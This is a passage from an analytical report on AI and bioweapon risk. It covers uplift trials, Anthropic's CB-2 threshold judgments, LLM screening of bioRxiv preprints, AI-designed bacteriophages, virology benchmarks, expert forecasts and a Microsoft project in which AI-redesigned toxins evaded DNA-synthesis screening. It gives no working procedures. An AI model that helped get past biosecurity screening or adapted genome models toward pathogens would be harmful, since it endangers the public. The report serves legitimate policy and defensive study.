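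| *Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026 | Beam and Kimi K3 | A few novices writing plans | No material help found |

Only one of these trials took place in a laboratory. In the others, graders judged answers or plans, so those trials can't show whether anyone could have carried out the plans. A plan that scores 63% may be no more useful than one that scores 25% if both contain a mistake that would make the project fail. But a planning trial can cover a whole project, including choices that participants in the laboratory trial didn't have to make.

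*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists further problems with such trials, including finding suitable participants, recruiting enough of them and making the test realistic. It adds that researchers have lacked clear criteria for which uplift matters, and proposes some, such as testing only scenarios meant to cause at least 100 casualties. Researchers don't seem to have published a controlled laboratory trial of how much AI helps trained biologists, even though many warnings are now about skilled attackers.

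### Anthropic's judgments in late 2026

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

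Anthropic assumes that its recent leading models have reached CB-1, but says it does so as a precaution because the question is hard to settle. When it released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it concluded that the model didn't reach CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". By September it had reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 says that the model shared several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold.

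Anthropic based its judgment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on tests with people. Biology experts who tried to plan catastrophic scenarios with it gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, which meant that it saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in neighboring fields. Nobody gave it a 4, the score for insight comparable to a world-leading expert's. The experts rated their scenarios as largely feasible, but a group of Anthropic's science fellows produced only marginally feasible plans in a similar exercise. The model produced few original ideas, presented guesses as facts, and made errors that non-experts tended to miss.

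In a defensive exercise, five biologists with doctorates each worked with an LLM expert for 16 hours on protecting crops from an invented disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease. The graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' teams from the other three, and the best of those three beat one of the specialists' teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. But no team worked without it, so the exercise can't show how much it contributed.

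Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November and again judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary that quotes the company's findings. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz expects some future model to bring a sudden jump and doubts that tests like these would reveal it in advance. He also wants Anthropic to explain what result would have crossed the threshold.

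In its outside *Review of the CB risk determination* for Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR also agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but objected that the company had not asked any third party to verify it. MCNAIR suspected that one automated test understated the model's ability, because the human competitors had perhaps two to ten times as many resources.

Anthropic's judgments about bioweapon risk are hard to call alarmist. The company has repeatedly decided that its models fall short of the more serious threshold, and people who wanted a stricter process have agreed. Its overall estimate of the risk from known weapons rose only slightly, from "very low but not negligible" in February 2026 to "low, but still not negligible" by September. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had downgraded its February verdict and had left its bioweapon filters off for 133 million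 exchanges with contractors. A critic could reasonably ask how worried the company had been, though its contractors are not a random sample of the public.

### What would change minds

Critics should take the warnings more seriously if novices using 2026 models complete a full set of laboratory tasks much more often than novices with only the internet. If Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley are right, this won't happen without teachers or colleagues. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

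A convincing trial would have to be large. If 6% of novices succeeded without AI and 12% with it, a trial would need about 700 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, more than four times as many as took part in 2025. Giving participants more time or somewhat easier tasks would raise the success rates and reduce the number needed.

If such a trial found almost no difference, even among people well trained in using the models, those who warn about beginners should worry less, but the result would do little to reassure those worried about skilled attackers. The most useful study for the second group would give trained biologists an unfamiliar but harmless laboratory project and test whether AI lets them finish it without the specialist they would normally need. If it did, critics could rely less on the argument about tacit knowledge, because these participants would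 already have most of it. A negative result would give Anthropic much better evidence than a few experts' ratings for its view that its models can't replace scarce experts.

Critics would also have to reconsider if investigators found that AI had helped a real weapons project solve a problem its members couldn't solve alone. If capable open-weight models were available for years without any such case, that would gradually support the critics, but only if somebody was in a position to notice one. Intelligence agencies are the most likely to know whether a case has occurred, but they may not be able to tell either side.

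## Are defenders of open science naive about misuse?

Critics think defenders of open science underestimate misuse partly because a biologist whose published method helps a weapons project will probably never hear about it. Kaufman pointed out that biology's openness developed through work on natural disease, where there is no adversary to learn from published papers. Scientists are also rewarded for publishing, while the public bears most of the harm if someone misuses the result years later.

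Critics add that few biologists learn to think about an adversary. *Anthrax revisited*, a review of the risks from anthrax, says scientists are still largely unaware that hostile people can misuse their results. The British seminars support this, since very few of the life scientists in them had thought about misuse, but the last seminar was in 2008. *Grand challenge in biosafety and biosecurity* calls open science itself a "problematic development for biosecurity", mainly because of preprints.

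### Smith and Sandbrink's analysis

Smith and Sandbrink (2022), in *Biosecurity in an age of open science*, made a more careful version of the argument. They think that openness helps defend against disease in most of biology, because it makes research more reliable and efficient. They worry about a small subset, especially work on engineering viruses, and about what scientists share besides the paper:

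- Open code for redesigning proteins can reduce the laboratory work and expertise a user needs, whatever the user wants to make.
- Some datasets record how thousands of changes to a virus affect its behavior. Vaccine designers need this information, but it could also guide an attacker, and it becomes more useful as software improves.
- Detailed protocols can replace some tacit knowledge, which helps students but also people with bad intentions or unsuitable laboratories.

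Preprints make this harder to control. Smith and Sandbrink cite an analysis in which 68% of preprint servers did some screening before posting, though not necessarily for security. They also compared the policies of three large servers. medRxiv had a history of declining work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but made an exception for the COVID-19 virus because people needed the results quickly. bioRxiv screened for biosecurity risks but didn't publicly define them. arXiv, which covers physics, computing and some biology, didn't mention security. At least one paper that bioRxiv had turned down over public health concerns later appeared on arXiv.

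Smith and Sandbrink suggest that the main preprint servers agree not to post a paper one of them has flagged until experts have reviewed it. This is more practical than coordinating thousands of journals, because there are only a few major servers. For risky data, they recommend copying how researchers already handle patient records. Researchers who want to use a British database of family doctors' records must pass a screening and have their research plans reviewed before they get access. GISAID's user agreement, by contrast, doesn't require users to say what their research is for.

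Smith and Sandbrink also think that open science could make research safer. Its advocates encourage preregistration, in which researchers file a plan before they start so that they can't quietly change it to fit the results. The preregistration form could include questions about misuse. Some journals also review the plan before the work begins, so an editor could consult a biosecurity expert while it is still possible to change or cancel the experiment. However, these formats suit studies that test a hypothesis, and Smith and Sandbrink admit that the most worrying biology is usually exploratory.

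They borrowed from two cultures when they released their own work. They posted a preprint, and Smith invited comments on an EA forum but asked readers to email anything that might be an information hazard.

### Screening 52,000 preprints

Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, tried to measure how much dual-use information scientists post. They collected the titles and abstracts of 52,713 bioRxiv preprints from 2024 and 2025. A keyword search, mostly for the names of dangerous agents on government lists, narrowed these to 2,361. They had an LLM, GPT-4.1, score the 1,000 most recent of these from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria: nine for dual-use research, three for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, and five for risky technical detail. The model scored each preprint three times, and they flagged any that averaged 3 or more on at least one criterion.

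The model flagged 232 of the 1,000 preprints (23%), including 114 on the dual-use criteria. Only 13 had flags in all three groups. All 1,000 had already matched a keyword, so the 23% rate doesn't apply to the whole collection. If the model had flagged the other 1,361 matches at the same rate, about 1% of the collection would have a flag. That is still more than 20 times the rate at which Nature Publishing Group flagged biology submissions in 2005–2008. Either the editors missed many papers they should have flagged, or the model flags too many.

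The study's checks don't show which is true. Sharma and colleagues ran their system on 500 bioRxiv preprints without the keywords and 500 random arXiv papers, and the average scores were close to zero. This shows that the system can tell papers about dangerous pathogens from papers about other things, as the keyword search already could, but not that it can tell a dangerous pathogen paper from a harmless one. A second LLM gave the 1,000 preprints an average score of 0.19, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's repeated scores were consistent enough for even tentative conclusions on only eight of the 17 criteria. The researchers did no large-scale check with human experts.

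The instructions to the model also set a low threshold for flagging studies. One worked example was a study of how several strains of bird flu spread between hamsters. The example doesn't mention anyone enhancing a virus, but the model was to give the study a 3 for "enhancement", enough for a flag, because comparing the strains implied that the virus could adapt.

A flag therefore means a title or abstract touches on a subject that biosecurity reviewers care about. It doesn't show that the full paper would help an attacker or that its authors ignored the risk. Sharma and colleagues say much the same and insist they aren't accusing anyone of negligence. One of their examples, a study of a bat coronavirus, also appeared in *PLOS Pathogens*, so the journal could have objected but evidently saw no reason to.

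The annotated dataset was released so that others could check the work. A machine-learning researcher would expect this, but someone who follows Bakerlee and Alexanian's rules might not want a list of flagged papers made public.

The keyword search could also miss new kinds of risk. It would probably have missed the preprint on the AI-designed bacteriophages, one of the most debated on bioRxiv in 2025.

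### The AI-designed bacteriophages

That preprint came from Stanford University and the Arc Institute. *Science* published the final version, *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026), on 6 August 2026. The researchers used the Evo models to write complete genomes resembling that of ΦX174, an 11-gene phage that biologists have studied for decades. According to The Decoder's *Stanford and Arc Institute scientists used AI to design new viruses*, the models proposed about 700,000 genomes, and the team built and tested 285 of them. Sixteen worked, and the most unusual was about 93% identical to its closest known relative, different enough to count as a new species under some guidelines.

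The experiment had a medical purpose. Doctors sometimes use phages to treat infections that antibiotics can't cure, but bacteria can become resistant to phages too. According to Scientific American, Brian Hie, who led the work, said bacteria would find it harder to resist a mixture of genetically different phages than a single one. The team bred two strains of *E. coli* that resisted ΦX174. A mixture of the new phages and ΦX174 overcame both strains within two rounds of growth, while a mixture of natural phages still failed after five. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Used A.I. to Design New Viruses* mistakenly calls these bacteria antibiotic-resistant. The result is promising, but nobody has yet treated a patient with these phages.

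The team took several precautions. It relied on the gaps in Evo 2's training data and also checked that the models couldn't, on their own, generate viruses that infect humans, animals or plants. The researchers chose a harmless phage as the template and kept designs whose host-binding protein resembled the template's. Arc Institute's *How We Built the First AI-Generated Genomes* (2025) reports that the working phages grew on two related laboratory strains of *E. coli* but not on six others. The team worked in dedicated safety cabinets, a stricter form of containment than the rules required, and never took equipment out of the area. Its paper advises anyone who designs whole genomes to consult safety and security professionals throughout the project.

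Critics mostly worried about what other people would do next. The geneticist Craig Venter had "grave concerns" about anyone applying the method to dangerous viruses. In *AI-designed viruses created for the first time* (2025), the environmental group Testbiotech said the work raised serious questions about health and the environment. In a commentary that *Science* published with the paper, Tom Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins wrote that the ability to compose viral genomes with AI now exists but "the governance to safely steer it does not," according to CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards*. They said nobody should use AI to generate the genomes of pathogens that infect humans, animals or plants.

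The openness of the models made this worry more pressing. McCarty noted in *AI-Designed Phages* that the versions adapted for the study were free to download, and that a motivated person could in principle try to adapt Evo 2 for human viruses. Arc Institute's statement that Evo "cannot generate human viral sequences" is therefore too strong. The published paper claims this only for the models as originally trained. Tina Hernandez-Boussard, who advised the team on safety, has warned that AI models can get around safeguards.

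Samuel King, the lead author, answered that the method is difficult and takes a lot of time and expertise. In Live Science's *AI can now be used to design brand-new viruses*, he said that anyone trying to make a deadly virus would probably find older methods easier, and that the work "doesn't currently lower the barrier" to more dangerous uses. Several outside scientists partly supported him. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, Jordi García Ojalvo of Pompeu Fabra University considered the risk lower than with ordinary LLMs, because someone has to test each design in a laboratory and few work. Tom Ellis of Imperial College London told Al Jazeera that this genome was the easiest to design, and guessed that designing one as large as the COVID-19 virus's would be around 100 times harder.

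These answers are reasonable for the method as it was in 2025, but they give little reassurance about later models. Allison Berke of RAND told *Scientific American* ("Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?") that nobody has a good sense of how quickly the ability to design viruses is improving. Researchers also don't know whether a model needs data on a specific virus to recreate it or could do so from more general data. If general data is enough, leaving the most dangerous viruses out of the training data would protect less than it seems to.

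The order of publication supports Smith and Sandbrink's point about preprints. The study had been public for almost 11 months when Inglesby and Hanke's commentary appeared, and others had already adapted the model for new tasks, so peer review couldn't have kept the method private, though it could improve the paper.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders of openness can cite the phage study as evidence that scientists do weigh misuse. Hanke called the decision to exclude some viruses "quite commendable", especially since no official rule required it. Juli Peretó of the University of Valencia said in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI designs functional bacteriophages from scratch* that the precautions went beyond what the law required. When Microsoft researchers found that AI-designed toxins could get past DNA screening, they alerted trusted experts and helped fix the software before publishing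 in 2025. In the survey of American life scientists, 15% of respondents had changed their behavior because of dual-use concerns without being told to.

But one team's caution doesn't ensure that the next team will be careful. Toby Webster of Sentinel Bio told Scientific American that the field is "running on a lot of goodwill". Smith and Sandbrink cite an estimate that only 1% of countries properly oversee dual-use work on especially dangerous pathogens. It is unfair to call researchers like King and Hie naive, but the charge is fairer against a system that would have let them skip nearly all of these precautions.

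The defenders' complaint about the burdens of restrictions is also strong, because people who propose restrictions seldom estimate those burdens. Sharma and colleagues suggest that journals could show detailed methods only to authenticated researchers, as some genetic databases do, but don't estimate how many legitimate readers would lose access. Smith and Sandbrink report complaints that one such database, run by the US government, is needlessly hard to use. They also warn that judging applicants by their institution's record could shut out scientists in poorer countries, and that researchers with sloppy or invented data might cite security to avoid showing it. Gatekeeping also costs money. Microsoft created an endowment to pay for the storage and review of its restricted data, an expense few university laboratories could afford.

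Defenders also argue that most risky knowledge is already public, so withholding new papers would achieve little. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* calls the 1918 flu genome, published in 2005, a landmark case, and no journal can withdraw it now. This is a good argument against withholding what a competent attacker can easily find. It is weaker for new findings, such as large datasets on viral mutations. Information that is already public may also become more dangerous as AI makes it easier to use.

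Finally, defenders of open science say it is naive to expect secrecy to hold. Authors can take a rejected preprint to another server, and other teams soon rebuilt AlphaFold 3 when DeepMind kept its code closed. "People who want to do harm will probably do harm," the social scientist Gabrielle Samuel said in a WIRED article quoted in infoDOCKET's *Making Science More Open is Good for Research—but Bad for Security* (2022). Samuel still concluded that people should try to reduce misuse. A restriction that only delays an attacker can be worthwhile if others use the time to prepare defenses and the benefit exceeds what honest researchers lose.

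### Measuring misuse and the cost of restriction

Nobody has good figures for either side of that comparison. *Embrace experimentation in biosecurity governance* argues that people often introduce new ways of governing biology without evaluating or comparing them.

An audit could begin with the 232 flagged preprints. If two experts each spent half an hour on every paper, the work would take 232 hours in total. They should also read a sample of preprints the model didn't flag, without knowing which papers were flagged. If most of the flagged papers would give an attacker nothing new, the preprint servers' permissive standards would look sensible. If the experts found many that the authors should have shortened or discussed with someone first, the charge of naivety would be much stronger.

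Learning how people use flagged work is harder, since an attacker won't cite it. AI companies could check whether the users they block for dangerous biology requests had been asking about flagged papers. DNA companies could check whether suspicious orders become more common after a related paper appears. A positive result from either check would be important evidence, but both checks would miss attackers who avoid both kinds of company.

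The burden of restriction is easier to measure. Databases with managed access could publish how many people apply, how long they wait and how many are refused, broken down by country. A funder could also put a random half of a group of harmless datasets behind an application form and count how often scientists reuse each half. For AI models, *BioTIER* sorts its 542 test questions by level of risk, which helps show whether a model is blocking ordinary biology along with the most dangerous requests. If restrictions delayed researchers by a few days and stopped almost no projects, defenders of openness would have less reason to oppose them for the riskiest work. If half the potential users gave up, advocates of restriction would have to show that it prevents enough misuse to justify the loss.

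## Whose expertise counts

Two experts could check all 232 flagged preprints in a few weeks, but the groups would disagree about whom to choose. A virologist might want people with experience growing viruses, while a security official might want people with a security clearance. The same disagreement arises over who should judge how dangerous AI models are. Nobody has seen an AI-assisted biological catastrophe, so everyone has to extrapolate from other things they know.

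### Five credentials

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimate the harm from a type of attack by multiplying the number of attempts a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm from a success. They found the evidence on biology too thin to set a numerical limit for AI companies. Their formula still helps explain the argument over whose expertise counts, because someone can know a lot about one of these numbers and very little about the others.

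Virologists with bench experience know how often routine steps fail and how long it takes to find out why. This helps them estimate the chance that an attack would succeed, at least for the laboratory work, but gives them no special insight into who would attempt one.

People who study past weapons programs know why projects with money and trained staff still went wrong. But they have only a few programs to learn from, and none had modern AI.

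Officials with access to classified intelligence may know who is trying to make biological weapons now. That intelligence is the best evidence on the number of attempts, but outsiders can't check it, and it may be weaker than they imagine. CGSR (2026), a security research center at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reported after a workshop that year that there was a growing appreciation of how uncertain knowledge of state programs is, and that the community had "a clearer sense of risk and danger than of extant threat".

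AI evaluators know how to get the best performance out of a model and how quickly last year's results go out of date, but many have never worked in a laboratory.

Superforecasters are generalists who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. They often know little biology, but they have a public record of accurate forecasts, which few virologists or intelligence analysts have.

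### Collins and Evans on kinds of expertise

Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, offered a vocabulary for arguments like this one. The two sociologists described several kinds of expertise, including:

- Contributory expertise, which is enough skill to add something to a field. A virologist who can design and run new experiments has it.
- Interactional expertise, which is enough understanding to have an interesting conversation with specialists without being able to do their work. Collins acquired it by studying physicists who search for gravitational waves. A review in American Scientist describes it as an ability to "talk the talk" without being able to "walk the walk".
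- Referred expertise, which is experience of mastering one field, applied to another. Managers of large physics projects use it when they oversee specialists.

Collins and Evans's main example is Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, after fallout from the Chernobyl disaster contaminated their hills. The farmers had no scientific qualifications, but they knew how sheep graze and where rainwater goes, and the government's scientists needed that knowledge. Collins and Evans therefore count the farmers as contributory experts. The farmers could contribute without learning radiation science, but the scientists needed to learn enough about sheep farming to absorb what the farmers knew, and they seemed reluctant to.

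In the biosecurity dispute, most people have contributory expertise in one field and at most interactional expertise in the others. An AI evaluator who has read hundreds of virology papers may write good test questions, but a virologist sees that the evaluator has never kept cells alive for a month. The evaluator, in turn, thinks the virologist has tried a chatbot once and wrongly considers that enough to judge it. A weapons historian thinks both underestimate how often organized projects fail, and an intelligence analyst thinks all three are guessing about the enemy. These criticisms can all be correct. Nobody in the debate has, or should seek, contributory expertise in AI-assisted biological attacks.

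Reading alone may not earn much respect either. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of notes on the sociologists' later book, explains that people who learn a field from its papers may not know which ones its researchers consider important. Many biologists suspect much the same of newcomers from effective altruism.

Collins and Evans also think that scientists who speak outside their own specialty should have no more authority than other citizens. They warn that people just outside a controversy tend to be more certain than those inside it, because outsiders hear a simplified version. These concerns apply both to a famous computer scientist who predicts engineered plagues and to a plant biologist who dismisses the idea.

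In their theory, Collins and Evans distinguish choosing the relevant fields from choosing the best people within a field, and admit that they have almost nothing to say about the first. They can rule out astrology, but they can't say whether a record of predicting elections is relevant to predicting epidemics, and much of the groups' disagreement is about questions like this. One way to make progress is to compare how people with different credentials perform.

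### The Virology Capabilities Test

The claim that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of experts at troubleshooting comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about experiments that have gone wrong. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the nonprofit and its collaborators built the test. They recruited virologists who had at least one year of graduate research experience and nearly six on average. Some 68 experts submitted more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed each question without knowing who had written it, and the team threw out any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image.

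To set the human baseline, the team asked virologists which methods they knew best and tested them on those. The virologists averaged 22.1%. The model o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. The 94% figure comes from comparing o3 with each virologist on the questions that person had answered. By this measure, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist.

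Experts averaged only 22% in their own specialties, which is strikingly low. SecureBio's explanation is that each correct answer represents the consensus of a few virologists, which one virologist alone is surprisingly bad at finding. Models may be better at this because they have learned from many people's writing. But virologists don't normally troubleshoot a failed experiment alone. The post's author, a virologist, remembers taking pictures of cells to several colleagues during a PhD. A biologist can therefore object that the test compared models that had learned from many people with virologists working alone. A later study partly answered this objection by having five teams of virologists take the test, and o3 matched the best team.

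SecureBio also partly accepts the objection that a person must already know a lot of virology to ask such detailed questions. It replies that tutorials and AI models can help a beginner reach the point of getting stuck, where the test begins. That is plausible, but the test can't show how many beginners get that far or could act on the answer. In the trial with 153 novices, people who had o3 and similar models did no better on the main measure.

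In a few cases the models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers, and SecureBio has begun to ask how to measure progress once experts are no longer a reliable standard. SecureBio also says the test doesn't measure how hazardous a model is, because it covers standard methods and leaves out the most dangerous material.

Companies don't always run the whole test. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* left out the 172 image questions from a 279-question version, although SecureBio considers reading images a large part of laboratory troubleshooting. Experts scored 21.1% on the remaining text questions. A claim that a model "beats virologists" can therefore refer to quite different comparisons.

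The virologists also had a blind spot about LLMs. SecureBio asked some of them whether a model that matched their scores would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, but none was using an LLM at work.

### The 2025 forecasts

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, which it called the largest study of expert views on LLMs and biological weapons. The institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. It then asked how their answers would change if AI models had certain abilities by early 2026.

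The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if a model could match the best of the five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The superforecasters' answers were similar, so credentials made little difference to the typical estimate.

Most participants, both experts and superforecasters, didn't expect a model to match the best team until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

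The forecasts are too inconsistent to conclude that the risk is now 1.5%. The experts gave a lower figure, 1.25%, for a world in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, which should be at least as dangerous as a high score on a written test. The difference between the two medians may be noise, but it suggests that the forecasts don't support an estimate much more precise than "several times the usual risk". The experts thought that safeguards on AI models, together with mandatory DNA synthesis screening, would reduce the 1.25% to 0.4%.

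The choice of experts may also have affected the result. Of the 46 experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 only in biosecurity and eight only in laboratory biology. Some had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity, and people who think the subject is overblown are less likely to attend such workshops.

### Who predicted the novice trial best

The organizers of the novice trial asked the institute to collect predictions before the results came in, which gave it a rare chance to check its forecasters. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes what 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists expected. The main question was what share of novices would complete all three central tasks.

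| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Everyone surveyed | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' median forecast for novices with AI was about 35 percentage points too high, and the superforecasters' was about 11 points too high. The biosecurity experts' median forecasts fell between those of the other two groups.

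The virologists' mistake is surprising, because biologists usually argue that laboratory work is harder than outsiders think. Perhaps people who have done a procedure hundreds of times forget what it was like to learn it. Although the virologists were furthest off on how many novices would succeed, they were closer than the superforecasters on the question at the center of the AI debate, which is how much AI would raise the success rate. AI made no significant difference, whereas the virologists' median forecasts implied that it would raise the rate by a third and the superforecasters' implied that AI would double it.

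The groups were also small, and none of the differences Parry and colleagues tested between them was statistically significant. The researchers then resampled the answers repeatedly. In more than 75% of the resamples, superforecasters had the lowest forecasts, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists, which makes that ranking likely but far from certain.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again after seeing the results and one another's forecasts. The question about catastrophe covered outbreaks caused by accident or on purpose that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage in 2028. Twenty-six people lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the middle half of answers covered a much narrower range. People who disagree about AI and biology can evidently move closer together when they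 look at the same evidence, although some may simply have moved toward the group after seeing its forecasts.

The respondents expected novices' success rates with AI to rise only slowly. Their median forecast was that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if the trial were repeated with newer models in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They said their estimate of catastrophic risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% if 25% of novices with AI succeeded and 5% of those without it did.

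### From one trial to a catastrophe

The superforecasters' result is a reason to include them in risk assessments, but a weak reason to prefer their estimates of catastrophe. The novice trial was a single event in which few people succeeded, so anyone inclined to guess low would have done well. In the 2025 study, superforecasters underestimated AI and were as wrong as the experts about when it would match the best virologists. They expected too much of AI in the novice trial. Like nearly everyone else, they may have a poor sense of how test scores translate into practical help.

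Accuracy on the trial also had little to do with estimates of catastrophic risk. Before seeing the results, the 15 most accurate respondents (ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts) gave a median estimate of 0.18%, close to the whole group's 0.3%. The middle half of these 15 respondents' estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, a more than 70-fold difference.

Events are unlikely to show who was right. The chance of a decade without such an epidemic is about 97% if the true risk is 0.3% a year and about 86% if it is 1.5%, so ten years without one would hardly favor either estimate.

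The two studies also suggest that experts don't necessarily become alarmed when something they said would alarm them happens. In 2025 the median expert said the risk would be 1.5% once a model matched the best virologists. By the time of the second survey a model had done so, yet the median was again 0.3%. The respondents and the definition of the epidemic were somewhat different, and some respondents may not have known about o3, but the result still matters for any AI company that plans to tighten its safeguards when experts become worried.

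### The national-security survey

Security professionals sound more certain. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 people for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, between April and July 2026. Of these, 87% had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. Among all respondents, 72% ranked deliberate misuse by adversaries, a category that included biological and cyber weapons, among the top three threats from AI.

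The most quoted finding is that 70% of respondents think AI meaningfully increases the risk of bioweapons development or soon will. Bettelheim and Owens reported this as a result from a survey of more than 100 experts, but only 25 people answered the section on chemical and biological weapons, so the 70% is about 17 people. Most of the 25 were specialists in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A third of those who answered thought AI was already increasing the risk, 37% expected it to within two or three years, and 12% thought it probably never would.

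The survey's sample of 25 wasn't random, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 18 points. The researchers invited people through professional networks and acknowledge that the sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important issue. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of AI, supported the survey.

In their written answers, security experts also argued about laboratory skill. Respondents broadly agreed that AI can already design pathogens, but one called such designs "neat and exciting and scary" and far less important than the ability to grow, store and spread a pathogen. Respondents disagreed about whether to worry more about small groups or states.

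At the launch event, Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security was surprised by how much the respondents agreed about the risk. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that she hears less agreement from people who build biological AI models or have worked in a laboratory. This may be because security experts know about threats that biologists don't, because they know less about what can go wrong in laboratory work, or because their job is to look for threats. The survey results don't show which of these explanations apply, and the survey included no predictions about biology that researchers could soon check.

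### Who should sit on a panel

Virologists and their critics already disagree about who should judge risky experiments, and a panel on AI and biology would face the same question.

Collins and Evans would separate technical questions from political ones. Whether a model can help a novice grow cells is a technical question, which they would leave to people with relevant experience, with or without a degree. How much risk the public should accept in exchange for faster vaccine research is a political question, and a virologist has no more right to settle it than anyone else. Mixing the two can make a disagreement about values look like one about facts. In the security survey, for example, respondents were deeply split over how large a risk of an AI-caused global catastrophe would be acceptable.

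Collins and Evans also argue that when only one group understands another's field, that group is responsible for combining what both know. For AI and biology, this responsibility would probably fall on the evaluators who turn virologists' judgments into a verdict on a model. If the evaluators can't do it well, Collins and Evans advise bringing in someone who can speak for the other side. AIDS activists in the United States took on that role themselves by learning the language of clinical trials.

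*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports on a workshop on turning test results into estimates of risk. Participants thought that meaningful estimates need people who know the subject deeply and understand AI development well, and that very few people do both. They suggested generalist forecasters as a partial substitute. They also discussed using LLMs to simulate experts, but such simulations have been inconsistent across models and are hard to check.

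Classified knowledge is harder to include, because a cleared member can't explain it to the rest of a panel. The panel could ask for numerical estimates without explanations. The organizers of a large forecasting tournament in 2022 did this for questions about catastrophic pathogens, because written explanations might have revealed information hazards. But the other members then can't tell whether an estimate is based on good intelligence or a hunch.

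Some researchers already consult people who disagree. In its acknowledgments, the GovAI paper *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* thanks people on both sides of the argument over tacit knowledge, including Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and RAND's Roger Brent. It also thanks Kevin Esvelt and Chris Bakerlee, who are among those most worried about engineered pandemics.

A permanent panel could go further by having every member write down a prediction before each new uplift trial or laboratory test, then publishing how accurate the predictions were by type of credential. A dozen such trials would show whether virologists keep overestimating beginners and whether the superforecasters' success was luck, though not who is right about catastrophe.

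## Where joint testing and risk assessment run into trouble

Even a panel with all the right experts still has to agree on what to test, whom to tell and what to publish. In a project that Microsoft and the DNA company Twist Bioscience began in late 2023, the first repairs took days, but the argument about publication lasted well over a year.

The project started when Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann found that freely available AI tools could redesign known toxins so that DNA companies' screening software didn't recognize them. On a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann said the major screening systems had a fix within a week or two and the team wrote a first paper within a month. They then spent "a year and a half to nearly two years" working out what they could responsibly say.

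### Choosing the threats

People who test a safeguard must choose which dangers to test it against. An intelligence analyst would start with what adversaries are working on, while someone who follows Bakerlee and Alexanian's rules would avoid thinking up new dangers. Horvitz and Wittmann started with ricin, a well-known poison. The team later expanded the test to 72 proteins: 62 toxins, most of them already under export controls, and ten proteins from viruses. Few people could object to this choice, since it gave attackers no new targets. But it also meant the test couldn't show whether the software would catch a danger missing from the public lists.

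DNA companies face the same problem whenever they screen an order. Expert 5 in the 80,000 Hours interviews complained that the government tells screeners about only some of the sequences it considers dangerous, which treats the screeners as "untrusted third parties". The expert thought this was probably the best argument against the whole idea of information hazards. If the government doesn't tell screeners about a sequence it knows is dangerous, a company may make it for anyone who orders it.

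Officials have some reason to hesitate, because the industry's main consortium has more than 40 members in ten countries, and a list shared with all of them would be hard to keep secret. Another problem, which Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* explains, is that government lists aren't organized by sequence, so somebody has to work out which stretches of DNA correspond to each listed danger. In 2025 the consortium created a separate group to agree on a list of sequences that screening should catch. That list should help with dangers that are already public, but for secret ones the government would probably have to give some screeners clearances or check suspicious orders itself.

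### Deciding whom to tell

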